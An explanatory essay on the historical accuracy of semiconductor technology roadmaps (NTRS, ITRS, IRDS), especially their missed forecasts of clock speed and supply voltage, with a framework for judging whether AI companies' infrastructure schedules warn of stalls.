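# How well industry technology roadmaps foresee stalls: the semiconductor record and AI infrastructure plans

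## What technology roadmaps are and how to judge whether one foresaw a stall

A technology roadmap is a published schedule of technical levels that an industry or company intends to reach by stated dates. The best-known example comes from the semiconductor industry. From 1992 its engineers issued joint tables reaching 15 years ahead, which listed the sizes, speeds, voltages and costs that each coming chip generation would need and marked in red the entries that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. Some of the trends in those tables later slowed or ended, and the old editions survive, so anyone can compare the published numbers with what happened. AI companies, chip makers, data-center builders and power suppliers now announce their own schedules. The semiconductor record gives some idea of how much warning to expect from such documents before growth falters.

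### Chip terms

A transistor is an electrical switch. A voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others, the source and the drain. The gate length is the distance the gate spans between source and drain, and a shorter gate generally makes a faster switch.

Half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line on a chip to the start of the neighboring parallel line. It shows how tightly a manufacturer can pack lines and is measured in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter.

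A node is the label of a manufacturing generation, such as "65 nm". Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that through the 1970s and 1980s, gate length and half-pitch were nearly the same number, which gave the node its name. These numbers diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. The industry's shared roadmap still based the node on a measured size. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) defines it by the half-pitch of DRAM, the standard main-memory chip, because DRAM had the tightest lines of any product.

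Clock frequency is the number of ticks per second of the signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits. A 3 GHz processor ticks three billion times a second. Supply voltage is the voltage that powers the chip. Lowering it reduces the energy used each time a transistor switches, and so the heat, but leaves less margin between the transistor's on and off states.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his projection on cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil too many chips. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the projection to a doubling every two years, according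 to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

People have quoted Moore's law with different doubling periods ever since. The 2001 ITRS gives 18 months in its introduction and "1.5 to 2 years" in its glossary. Over a 15-year roadmap, doubling every 18 months multiplies the count by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 180. Anyone judging whether Moore's law stalled therefore has to specify the doubling period first.

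Most of the increase in transistors per chip came from shrinking them. If every length in a transistor falls by 30 percent, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of what it was, so about twice as many fit in the same space.

Moore's law by itself is silent on speed and heat. The rule for those came from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Divide all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltages, by the same factor κ, and raise the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside stays the same, because voltage and distance shrink together. Current (I) falls by κ, and so does capacitance (C), the charge a circuit must move per volt. Then:

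- The delay of a circuit is VC/I, which falls by κ, so it can run κ times faster.
- The power it uses is VI, which falls by κ².
- Its area also falls by κ², so power per unit of area does not change.

Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors could run faster at constant power density. For one generation, the scaling factor κ is about 1.4, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and runs no hotter. Dennard and colleagues built transistors at two sizes, with κ = 5, and found that the measured currents matched the rule. The exception was the small current that still flows below the voltage at which a transistor turns on. Shrinking the transistor does not make this current fall off faster as the voltage drops.

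The two rules can fail separately. Transistor counts can keep doubling after clock speeds have stopped rising, so whether a roadmap foresaw a stall depends on which quantity is being judged.

### Who made the roadmaps, and why

The American roadmaps grew out of a trade rivalry with Japan. By 1985 Japanese companies made 92 percent of the DRAM sold in the United States, according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023). Gargini is a former Intel technologist who has chaired the roadmap effort. In 1987 the US government and 14 chip companies set up SEMATECH, a consortium to catch up with Japan in manufacturing. An older body, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), already funded shared university research.

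*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an insider account of how the chip industry began planning together. SEMATECH held planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 a federal advisory committee helped run a workshop on bringing a one-gigabit memory chip to early production by 2000, about a generation ahead of the expected pace. Chip makers thought this was possible but doubted it was worth the money. The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, to take over the work. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Irving, Texas, and drew up a plan running to 2007. The SIA sponsored the effort, SRC and SEMATECH organized it, and Gordon Moore chaired it.

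That was the first edition of what became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Further editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In April 1998 the SIA invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the five regions together sponsored the ITRS. They published a full edition every odd year from 1999 and usually updated the tables in even years. The ITRS ran until 2015. In May 2016 the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it under the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, with support from a Japanese and a European research body. IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* page lists a 2025 update as the latest. In 2020 Intel, Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC were the only companies still pursuing the smallest logic chips. The committee in charge of the IRDS in 2023 had members from Europe, Japan and the United States but none from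 Korea or Taiwan.

Competing chip makers wanted a common timetable because none of them could move to a new generation alone. Each generation needs new exposure machines, materials, packages and testers, all ready at about the same time, from suppliers who must start years earlier. According to the ITRS, first versions of new manufacturing tools typically reach chip makers 24 months before volume production and improved versions 12 months before. The research behind them starts earlier still. A supplier designing a machine for the chips of 2004 wants to know what line width those chips will have, and to be sure that several customers will want it in the same year. A common timetable could also keep chip makers from each paying for the same research.

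The semiconductor roadmaps stated what the industry needed and by when, but nobody had committed to delivering it. Irei Kyu points out in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* that they contained no market analysis and no plan for carrying out the research.

### Target or forecast

The chip roadmaps mixed targets, which are levels the industry must reach to stay on trend, with forecasts, which are levels the author expects. The 2001 edition describes itself as a challenge and poses the question of what the industry would have to develop to "stay on Moore's Law", but a few pages later it calls the dates in its tables "current best estimates".

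Spencer and Seidel report that, for the 1994 edition, many experts doubted that the pace could hold for another 15 years, but nobody could agree on a rule for slowing it down, so the coordinating committee assumed that Moore's law would continue. Because the smooth line to 2010 in that edition was an assumption rather than a finding, it is weak evidence that the participants expected smooth progress. IEEE's *What is the IRDS™?* makes a bolder claim for the current successor, calling it "a set of predictions".

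A roadmap's table can list targets beyond a technical barrier that its writers foresaw, with the warning given in the table's color coding or in the text. The target numbers alone are therefore not enough to judge whether the roadmap gave warning.

### Stall or delay

After a delay, growth resumes at the old rate, so the trend line on a logarithmic graph moves to the right and keeps its slope. A stall is a lasting fall in the slope. The 2001 ITRS drew a similar distinction among its red entries, between values the industry would reach "perhaps late" and values it would never reach.

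A delay and a stall look identical at first because both appear as a missed date. Suppose a new generation normally takes three years. If one takes four and the next takes three again, that was a delay. If every generation from then on takes four, the trend has stalled, even though each new edition of the roadmap may show only a one-year slip.

DRAM milestones that Kyu collected across roadmap editions show a real case of a slowing pace. The 2013 edition listed a memory cell of 0.00194 square micrometers for 2016, and the 2017 edition listed it for 2019. Three smaller sizes, planned for later years, also moved back by exactly three years. In the 2013 table, cell size was due to halve about every two and a half years. In the four years between the editions, the size listed for the year of issue fell from 0.0047 to 0.00265, a halving about every five years. On those figures the pace had dropped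 by nearly half, although the 2017 table taken alone looks like the 2013 table with a delay.

### Four verdicts

A hypothetical example shows the possible outcomes. Chip density starts at 1 unit in 2000 and doubles every two years, reaching 16 in 2008. The stall begins then, and density doubles only every four years, reaching 32 in 2012 and 64 in 2016.

| Edition | What its table shows | What happened | Verdict |
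|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No known way past 4 units, due in 2004 | 8 units in 2006, 16 in 2008 | False alarm |
| 2002 | Doubling every two years to 256 units in 2016, no warning | 64 units in 2016 | Missed |
| 2004 | 16 units in 2008, then doubling every four years | The same | Foreseen |
| 2012 and 2016 | Doubling every two years from the current level; 128 units due first in 2016, then in 2018 | Doubling every four years | Masked |

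Masking is the hardest to catch, because each edition shows healthy growth and only someone who compares the two can see that the date for 128 units has moved. Changing the measure has the same effect. If chips in this example also doubled in area every four years, transistors per chip would still double every two years, and a publisher who switched from density to transistors per chip could publish a chart that showed no slowdown.

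Moore's 1975 revision of his own forecast is a good example of a foreseen stall. Kyu recounts that Moore split the growth so far into a part due to larger chips and finer lines and a part due to cleverer circuit design, and judged that design could contribute only about another factor of four. Moore therefore predicted a specific, slower rate. He gave the cause, the new rate and the date before the slowdown happened, which is about as much as anyone can ask of a warning. Few warnings are so complete, so a dated statement that a trend will end unless someone solves a named problem should also count.

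False alarms are hard to score when the warnings are conditional. The red entries of 2001 marked places where trends "might end if some real breakthroughs are not achieved", so the warning was still correct if the breakthrough arrived. It may even have helped produce the breakthrough. Gargini credits the ITRS with mobilizing the research that got the industry past its barriers around 2000, though he led the effort and is not a neutral source. For someone trying to predict a stall, the warning was still a false alarm. False alarms have to be counted because a roadmap with red in every column would appear to foresee every stall.

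### How an AI company's schedule differs

An AI company's announced schedule, unlike an industry roadmap, comes from one firm and covers data centers, chips and electricity that the firm itself will buy or build. The firm has commercial reasons to publish it, which may include raising money, winning customers or holding its place in a supplier's queue. The IRDS carries a notice that it is for technology assessment only, "without regard to any commercial considerations" about individual products. For the 2001 ITRS, 839 volunteers from chip makers, their suppliers, universities and government laboratories argued over the entries and marked the ones nobody could yet make. No outside panel reviews a company's building plan in this way and marks the sites that lack a grid connection.

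The firm also defines its own milestones. In the ITRS, a technology reached "production" when one manufacturer shipped 10,000 parts a month and a second followed within three months. A company that promises a gigawatt of computing capacity "online" by some year can decide what "online" means. Something similar happened with node names, which for decades matched a physical length in the transistor, as Intel (2024) acknowledges in a note on its own renamed processes. Gargini complains that companies then chose whatever definition suited them. He calculates that the most advanced processes of 2023 belonged to a 12 nm node by the half-pitch definition of 1994, although the names in use were 5, 3 and 2 nm.

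Such a schedule also doesn't fit neatly under target or forecast. It states an intention, which the company can abandon because customers or lenders lost interest. Growth in AI computing could therefore stall without any unsolved technical problem of the kind a chip engineer would have colored red. Comparing dates still works, but it takes more effort. The chip roadmaps were published as numbered tables, with the same rows from one edition to the next. A company's plans are scattered across press releases, earnings calls and permit filings, and someone outside the company has to match them up to see that a date has moved.

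## How the semiconductor roadmap set its targets and warnings

The 1999 edition of the ITRS gave 65 nm as the gate length of a fast processor in 2005. The 2000 update lowered that to 60 nm, and the 2001 edition cut it to 32 nm. ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001), the chapter on transistors, attributed the change to chip makers, who had already brought much shorter gates into production than the 1999 edition listed. Part of the drop came from a new way of measuring. Manufacturers had begun to print a gate and then etch it narrower, so the 2001 edition listed separate printed and physical lengths for 2005 (45 nm and 32 nm), which the 1999 edition had treated as equal.

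### One gate length and the rows that depend on it

The International Roadmap Committee, which had two to four members from each of the five regions, set the 32 nm figure before the working groups did their detailed calculations. Early in each cycle, the committee drew up a short set of tables, the Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics, covering half-pitch, gate length, chip size, power and cost. Twelve international working groups then wrote the chapters, on subjects such as wiring, testing and lithography (printing circuit patterns with light). Of the 839 volunteers in 2001, 54 percent worked for chip makers and 22 percent for their suppliers, according to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001). The groups met three times that year, for two days each, and the committee's tables were revised several times.

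The group responsible for building the transistor took the gate length as given and derived its requirements from it, using rules included in its chapter, ITRS's *Front End Processes* (2001). The edition listed a 65 nm gate for 2001 and a 32 nm gate for 2005, so those two columns show what the reduction meant for the other groups.

| Requirement | Rule | 65 nm gate | 32 nm gate |
|---|---|---|---|
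| Depth of source and drain beside the gate | 0.55 × gate length, ± 25% | 27–45 nm | 13–22 nm |
| Depth of source and drain under their contacts | 1.1 × gate length, ± 33% | 48–95 nm | 24–47 nm |
| Thickness of the metal compound on top of them | Half the contact depth | 35.8 nm | 17.6 nm |
| Allowed variation in gate length | 10% of gate length | 6.31 nm | 3.15 nm |
| Share of that variation left to lithography | Two thirds of the variance | 5.15 nm | 2.57 nm |

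The last row follows from adding variances, because printing and etching errors are independent. Lithography gets two thirds of the total variance, so its tolerance is the total of 3.15 nm times the square root of two thirds (0.82), or 2.57 nm. Some requirements tightened faster than the gate shrank. If the side walls of a gate lean by one degree, its length is off by 3.5 nm. That is 5 percent of a 65 nm gate but 11 percent of a 32 nm gate, which is more than the entire tolerance. From 2004, the table specifies vertical walls.

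Each of these rows depended on a row in the top tables, called its "driver". If the committee moved a driver a year earlier, the dependent rows also moved a year earlier by default in the first draft of the next edition. A working group therefore began, for example, with the junction depth that a 32 nm gate would need in 2005. The group separately used the color of the cell to record whether anyone could achieve that depth.

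### Working backward from a speed target

The transistor chapter also started from a target. The working group measured a transistor's speed as 1/τ, where τ = CV/I is the delay from Dennard's scaling rule, and required it to rise by 17 percent a year because it had done so in the past. (The clock frequency of finished processors was listed in separate rows.) A spreadsheet linked speed to voltage, leakage and the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. The engineers guessed initial values for these inputs, adjusted them until the speed met the target, and put the final values in the table.

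Over 15 years, the speed in that table rises by a factor of 10.7. The tradeoff is that the current leaking through a switched-off transistor rises a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10 microamperes per micrometer of width.

From 2010 on, adjusting the inputs was no longer enough to reach the target. The table lists the extra improvement in current that transistors would need on top of ordinary scaling as zero through 2007, then 30 percent in 2010, 70 percent in 2013 and 100 percent in 2016. The working group kept the speed line straight, where a forecaster might have bent it down, and listed the gap as another requirement, with yellow or red to show how hard it would be to meet.

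### The top-down incentive

The committee openly based the top tables partly on the "compelling economic strategy" of keeping up the historical pace. It described the tables as a "top-down business incentive" to balance the working groups' tendency to become conservative about their own requirements. The groups included the people who would have to deliver the tools and materials, so they had an obvious reason to prefer a later date.

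The 2000 update is an example of this incentive. In *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the update's top tables, the committee described three possible schedules for half-pitch. All three had 130 nm in 2001. The slowest reached 100 nm in 2005 and the middle one in 2004, when the fastest was already at 90 nm. The committee had not yet settled on a schedule, but it based all the top tables on the fastest, which it called the "most aggressive", and recommended it to the working groups as guidance. Some groups' tables did not yet use that schedule when the update appeared. The 2001 edition adopted it.

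Around 2000, the roadmap's targets were too slow rather than too optimistic. Half-pitch had been shrinking by 30 percent every two years since 1995, but even the most aggressive schedule assumed a return to three-year intervals. Semiconductor Digest found that the 2001 edition set half-pitch targets about two years earlier than the 1999 edition had, and gate-length targets almost six years earlier. The target date for a 25 nm gate, for example, moved from about 2013 to 2007.

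The roadmap's targets were biased toward continuing the long-run trend, which makes them too low when the industry speeds up and too high once a trend ends. The committee chose the pace before the engineers had said what they could do, so the engineers expressed their doubts in the roadmap's color coding rather than in its targets.

### What a red cell meant

In the roadmap's tables, a white cell meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it. A yellow cell meant that they knew of a solution, and a red cell meant that they knew of none they could manufacture. People called a column full of red cells a "Red Brick Wall".

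The working group had an explicit rule for coloring the cells for leakage through the gate's insulating layer. This layer has to get thinner as the gate gets shorter, and electrons pass straight through a layer that is too thin. A cell was white if ordinary silicon dioxide would leak little enough, yellow if the layer had to be an oxide with added nitrogen, which leaks about 100 times less, and red if only a "high-κ" material would do. A high-κ material stores more charge at a given thickness, so a thicker layer can do the same job. By this rule, the cells for mobile-phone chips turned red in 2005. The rule for the layer's thickness was stricter, making an entry red if even one of the requirements for leakage, uniformity and reliability had no known solution.

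The tables used red for two kinds of values. The experts expected to reach some of them, perhaps late, through a solution not yet found. They expected never to reach the others, either because a workaround would make the requirement irrelevant or because progress would end. Using the same color for both made the tables much less useful for foreseeing a stall.

The experts were hopeful about the red cells for phone chips in 2005. In the text, they named high-κ materials as the likely answer and expected them in production at about that time. A reader who saw only the table could not have distinguished these cells from one the experts had given up on. The edition describes each judgment as a consensus, so the experts may well have known the difference, but the table had no mark for it.

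In the tables for silicon wafers, each cell carried two additional color codes in its lower corners. One showed how much the chip maker depended on the requirement, from "showstoppers" down to "maintenance", and the other showed whether instruments existed to measure it. Neither code distinguished requirements that would be met late from those that would never be met.

Marking a problem red was also a way to ask for research money. In a set of slides, Kahng (2002), a chip-design researcher, offered an alternative definition of a "red brick" as something that requires billions of dollars in research investment. A working group that wanted its problem funded had some reason to color it red, which makes the color a less reliable warning.

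Some readers ignored the colors. The committee complained of a tendency to treat any number in the tables as "on the road to sure implementation" and called this "a serious mistake".

### Did the roadmap make itself come true?

If every supplier builds machines for the line width that the roadmap lists for 2004, chips with that width are more likely to appear that year, so publishing the forecast helps it come true.

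Le Masson, Weil and colleagues (2012), in *Why aren't they locked in waiting games?*, ask how an industry avoids a standoff in which each company waits for the others to commit to a technology. They use the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) as their example of "unlocking rules", which let companies work together on an organized set of emerging technologies before anyone knows which will succeed. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Intel and its predecessor Fairchild, traces the roadmaps to Gordon Moore and his closest associates, who needed other companies to develop materials and equipment on Intel's timetable and wanted to set "the direction and cadence of innovation". Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, is more cautious and treats the roadmap as one important element of a broader industrial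 arrangement.

Direct evidence shows that the roadmap influenced spending. Spencer and Seidel report that it became SEMATECH's strategic plan and that the US government used it to help prioritize research funding. The 1992 edition concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH's board responded by starting programs in those areas in 1993.

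It is harder to establish whether the roadmap also changed the industry's pace. Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) makes the best case that it did. From 1992, SEMATECH set out to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two. It used the roadmap to agree on timing and to direct research at the likely "showstoppers", and the industry did move to a two-year cycle. But Flamm also points to growing global competition, which would have pushed companies the same way. He was not a detached observer, because he had helped shape US policy toward SEMATECH as a government official. Kyu notes that the roadmaps' effect on the industry "had not been well studied", and there is no similar chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

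The published schedule worked more like a minimum pace that each company tried to beat than a fixed timetable. The 1994 edition scheduled the 250 nm generation for 1998, 180 nm for 2001 and 130 nm for 2004. According to the 2001 edition, they arrived in 1997, 1999 and 2001, so the lead grew from one year to three. The 2001 edition attributes this to companies often treating the top tables as targets to reach ahead of schedule. Flamm describes repeated calls to slow down and improve profits, which went unanswered because no company could be sure that its rivals would slow down too.

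### What coordination could not do

Agreement on a date can get a machine built sooner, provided that someone knows how to build it. Otherwise, the target date can move up without the technology being ready, as happened with the insulating layer under the gate. The 1999 edition tied the first high-κ materials for this layer to gates shorter than 65 nm, which it forecast for 2005. The expected date for 65 nm gates then moved up to 2001. Under the default rule, the date for the new material should also have moved up four years, but the working group doubted that any high-κ material would be in production before 2005. It expected manufacturers to extend the use of the old material in the meantime and accept more leakage and higher power consumption.

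Suppliers had similar trouble with the masks that carry the circuit pattern for printing. *Review of the 2001 ITRS update* describes the faster schedule as "very troublesome" for mask makers, who had less development time and were falling behind in controlling line widths.

Some limits are physical, and no invention can remove them. For example, a layer cannot be thinner than one molecule. The *Front End Processes* group expected that one molecular layer of silicon and oxygen would have to remain beneath any new insulator, so the equivalent thickness could never go below 0.3 nm. According to AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, the abstract of a talk, the trend by 1995 already pointed to a single molecular layer by 2005, and this prospect led to the international roadmap. Companies could then coordinate a search for other materials.

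One of the group's rules, which set the thickness at 0.024 times the gate length, eventually goes below the limit. It gives 0.8 nm for the 32 nm gate of 2005, the low end of the range in the table, but an impossible 0.22 nm for the 9 nm gate of 2016. The table lists 0.4 to 0.5 nm for 2016, close to the result of a second rule based on voltage.

Gate length also fell behind the roadmap, despite the common effort. The 2001 edition called for 25 nm in 2007, but the gates in Intel's new 2011 process were still 26 nm long.

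### Scoring a roadmap that people followed

A simple count of correct entries is therefore misleading. When the industry meets a coordinated target on time, that shows the plan worked, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the date without the plan. A miss can be more informative. The industry had strong reasons to reach 25 nm gates by 2007, so a lag of about four years suggests a real obstacle.

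The roadmap's entries are also not independent. Junction depth, contact depth and printing tolerance all follow from gate length, so if the gate length is wrong, they are all wrong. Scoring each cell separately counts the same forecast a dozen times, whether it was right or wrong. Because the committee started from the historical trend, extrapolating past data would have scored about as well for as long as the trend held. The real test of whether the roadmap added anything is its accuracy in the years around the end of a trend.

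It is fairer to judge red entries separately, by whether the trend in that row ended and how close that was to the date of the warning. Scoring them as forecasts would penalize the experts for numbers they had openly doubted, and leaving them out would remove many of the later years, where a stall would be most likely to appear.

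## Clock speed and supply voltage: the stall the roadmap missed

The 2001 edition of the ITRS projected processor clock speeds of 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Desktop processors sold in those years ran at roughly 3.5 and 4 GHz. Clock speeds climbed steeply until about 2004 and then almost stopped rising, although the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Supply voltage was due to fall to 0.4 V but stalled near 1 V. This explains much of the shortfall in clock speed, because the heat from a fast chip depends strongly on its voltage.

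The targets below come from the 2001 ITRS. The processors are well-known Intel desktop models, and the speeds in parentheses are the highest they reach in short bursts.

| Year | Clock target (GHz) | Voltage target, high-performance chips (V) | Processor on sale | Its clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.684 | 1.1 | Pentium 4 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 3.990 | 1.0 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.739 | 0.7 | Core 2 Extreme | 3.0 |
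| 2010 | 11.511 | 0.6 | Core i7-980X | 3.3 (3.6) |
| 2013 | 19.348 | 0.5 | Core i7-4770K | 3.5 (3.9) |
| 2016 | 28.751 | 0.4 | Core i7-6700K | 4.0 (4.2) |
| 2024 | none | none | Core i9-14900KS | 3.2 (6.2) |

The clock row was about right for three years, though a little low at the start, since Intel was already selling a 2 GHz chip in 2001. After 2004, actual speeds quickly fell behind the targets. The top speed dropped to 3.0 GHz in 2007 because Intel had replaced the Pentium 4 with a processor that did more work per tick. But from 2004 to 2016 the top speed in the table rose by less than 1 percent a year, and the 6.2 GHz that Intel's 2024 chip reaches in bursts is still below the target for 2007. Some expensive machines ran faster than desktops, but the 5.2 GHz that IBM's 2010 mainframe processor reached with elaborate cooling was less than half of that year's target.

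The roadmap's supply voltage forecast was wrong in the same way. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes how supply voltage fell steadily for many years and then levelled off. It puts the lowest workable voltage at about 0.2 V, a fifth of what chips used at the time, which implies that they ran at about 1 V. The roadmap had forecast 0.5 V for 2013.

### Where the doubling came from

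A processor handles each instruction in a series of steps, called pipeline stages, and advances it one stage per clock tick. Each tick has to last long enough for signals to pass through all the logic gates in the slowest stage. Engineers can therefore speed up the clock by making each gate faster, or by dividing the work into more stages with fewer gates in each.

In the roadmap's model through 2000, clock speed doubled with every generation of chips. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 1.4, and shorter pipeline stages contributed another 1.4. With a new generation every two years, clock speed would grow 41 percent a year.

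The design engineers measured the length of a stage in gate delays. One delay is the time an inverter, the simplest gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. According to the history in the 2007 edition, a stage was 32 delays long at the 180 nm node and 24 to 26 at the 130 nm node. The shorter stage raised speed by a factor of about 1.3, so this second source of speed was already contributing less than its share.

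There was also a limit to how short stages could usefully get. A circuit cannot produce a clean clock pulse with a period shorter than about six to eight gate delays. Returns diminish before that point because each stage ends in a small storage circuit that holds the result until the next tick, and this takes two or three delays however short the stage is. Storage takes up 6 to 9 percent of the tick in a stage of 32 delays, and 17 to 25 percent in a stage of 12. The roadmap's model therefore stopped shortening stages at 12 delays, a length projected for the 90 nm node. After that, clock speed could rise only as fast as the transistors improved.

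The 2001 targets show the effect. From 2001 to 2005 the clock target rises by a factor of 3.07. The transistor engineers' target of 17 percent a year accounts for a factor of 1.87, which leaves a factor of 1.64 to come from shorter pipeline stages. From 2005 to 2016 the clock target rises by a factor of 5.6, and the 17 percent a year accounts for all of it.

The engineers deserve credit for foreseeing a slowdown, from about 32 percent a year to 17, and for proposing a cause and a date that was within a year or so of the actual break. But growth in fact fell from about 30 percent a year to almost nothing, and their model had no mechanism that could produce a stall.

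### How the later editions revised the clock

The roadmap raised its target growth rate for clock speed shortly before clock speeds stalled. Design & Reuse reported the 1999 edition's figures as 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 4.15 GHz for 2005, or about 19 percent a year. The 2001 edition started lower, at 1.684 GHz, but reached 5.173 GHz in 2005.

The 2003 *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* kept the gate lengths of the 2001 edition. The committee was mostly watching for progress faster than the roadmap predicted, and planned to check during 2004 whether half-pitch would keep shrinking ahead of schedule. This was a reasonable concern, since the industry had beaten its roadmap for most of a decade, but clock speed fell short of the roadmap instead.

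In 2004, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor. Markov attributes the decision to the chip's high power density, which would have required awkward cooling. Other manufacturers kept clock speeds between 1 and 6 GHz and put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

The next edition of the roadmap did not respond to this. In July 2005 Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who sat on the roadmap committee, described the new proposal as "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several key scaling parameters, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The 2005 edition still projected that clock speed would rise by about 18 percent a year, in step with the speed of the fastest transistors.

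In 2007 the design working group cut projected clock-speed growth to a factor of at most 1.25 per three-year generation, or about 8 percent a year, starting from 4.7 GHz that year. It explained in a footnote that clocks had recently been slowing and that designers would have to trade speed against power to stay within 200 watts per chip. In the 2011 ITRS, the group cut the projection again, to 4 percent a year starting from 3.6 GHz in 2010.

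| Source of the target | 2010 (GHz) | 2013 (GHz) | 2016 (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| Trend adopted in 2007 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| 2011 edition | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Intel desktop chips, highest speed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Even the 2007 correction was too small. Its target for 2010, only three years away, overshot by about 60 percent, partly because its starting point was too high. IBM did sell a 4.7 GHz server chip in 2007, but ordinary desktop processors were far slower. The 2011 edition was close, but clock speeds had been nearly flat for about seven years by then, so it mostly recorded what had already happened.

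The 2011 revision also reversed the order of planning. Clock targets had previously followed from what transistors could do, but now the committee considered adjusting the transistor target to what designers needed. The transistor group was aiming for gains of 13 percent a year, while designers needed only 4 percent. Lowering the transistor target to 8 percent would still leave designers "headroom" and put less pressure on manufacturers.

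### What a missed voltage does to the clock

When a circuit switches on and off again, it charges a capacitance C up to the supply voltage V and then drains it. This draws an energy of CV² from the supply. If it happens f times a second, the power is

P = CV²f

where C is the total capacitance that switches in an average tick. Engineers call P the dynamic power, to distinguish it from the current that leaks when nothing is switching. Doubling the clock doubles the dynamic power, but doubling the voltage quadruples it.

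The 2001 targets for 2010 were 11.5 GHz at 0.6 V, within an allowable power of 218 watts. If the voltage stayed at 1.0 V and the rest of the plan worked, dynamic power would rise by a factor of (1.0 / 0.6)², or about 2.8. If all of the planned 218 watts was dynamic power, the chip would draw about 600 watts. To get back to 218 watts at 1.0 V, the designers would have to slow the clock by the same factor, to 4.1 GHz.

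That is very close to what manufacturers sold, though some of the agreement is luck. The power allowance didn't grow as planned either. According to the 2007 edition, processors had settled at about 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs and concerns about reliability. At 120 watts, the same calculation gives only 2.3 GHz. Actual chips ran faster, partly because designers learned to switch off the clock or the power in idle parts of the chip.

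The formula also explains the move to several cores. Two cores at half speed and 0.8 V produce the same total number of ticks per second as one core at full speed and 1.0 V, but use only 0.8², or 64 percent, of the power. Markov points out that this saves energy only if dividing the work between cores adds little overhead, and not every program divides easily.

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) anticipated multicore chips. It put several cores on each chip from the 130 nm node onward and doubled the number with each generation, partly to control power better. But it projected a faster clock as well, and did not foresee that the extra cores would arrive in place of one.

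### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes the threshold voltage. It switches faster when the supply voltage is further above that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep the same speed.

A transistor never turns off completely. Below the threshold voltage, the current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. Temperature sets this rate, which is why Dennard and colleagues found in 1974 that this current did not scale. If Dennard scaling reduces voltages to 60 percent, a transistor with a 1.0 V supply and a 0.30 V threshold goes to 0.6 V and 0.18 V. At the maximum rate, that 120-millivolt drop in the threshold makes the transistor leak a hundred times as much when it is off. On a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors, this current flows all the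 time and produces heat without doing any useful work.

Past a certain point, lowering the voltage therefore adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power. Manufacturers stopped lowering the threshold, so the supply voltage had to stay up too. The insulating layer under the gate, which also affects the threshold, had its own leakage problem.

The physics was already known. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and concluded that leakage would stay manageable until about 2004, the year Intel cancelled its 4 GHz chip.

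The roadmap's voltage targets had started to slip before the 2001 edition appeared. The 1999 edition listed 0.3 V as the lowest voltage, for 2014. The 2001 ITRS changed this to 0.4 V in 2016. The 2001 edition also scheduled 0.6 V for 2010, but the 2011 edition scheduled high-performance processors to go below 0.6 V only by 2025. The target had moved back about 15 years in ten years of editions, which meant that the downward trend in voltage had nearly stopped.

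Because voltage stopped falling, the roadmap's clock-speed forecasts failed too, and other forecasts relied on them. The 2001 edition used the same numbers for the fastest signals between a chip and its circuit board. Anyone designing packages or test equipment from that table would have been preparing for 11.5 GHz connections in 2010.

### Did the roadmap's experts see it coming?

The roadmap did identify the power problem. The 2001 edition lists power management among its "grand challenges" and warns that the power of high-performance processors would exceed package limits by a factor of 25 within 15 years. The design chapter adds that these limits would also make it hard to use extra logic on a chip efficiently.

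Yet this warning did not affect the clock row until 2007. The 2001 edition gave three reasons why the clock could not keep doubling every generation, and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four, mainly the limits on pipelines described above. Heat was part of the argument, because affordable packages discouraged very deep pipelines. But it was 2007, six years after the 25-fold warning and three years after Intel's cancellation, before the designers recognized "the additional limitation from maximum allowable power dissipation" and limited the clock accordingly.

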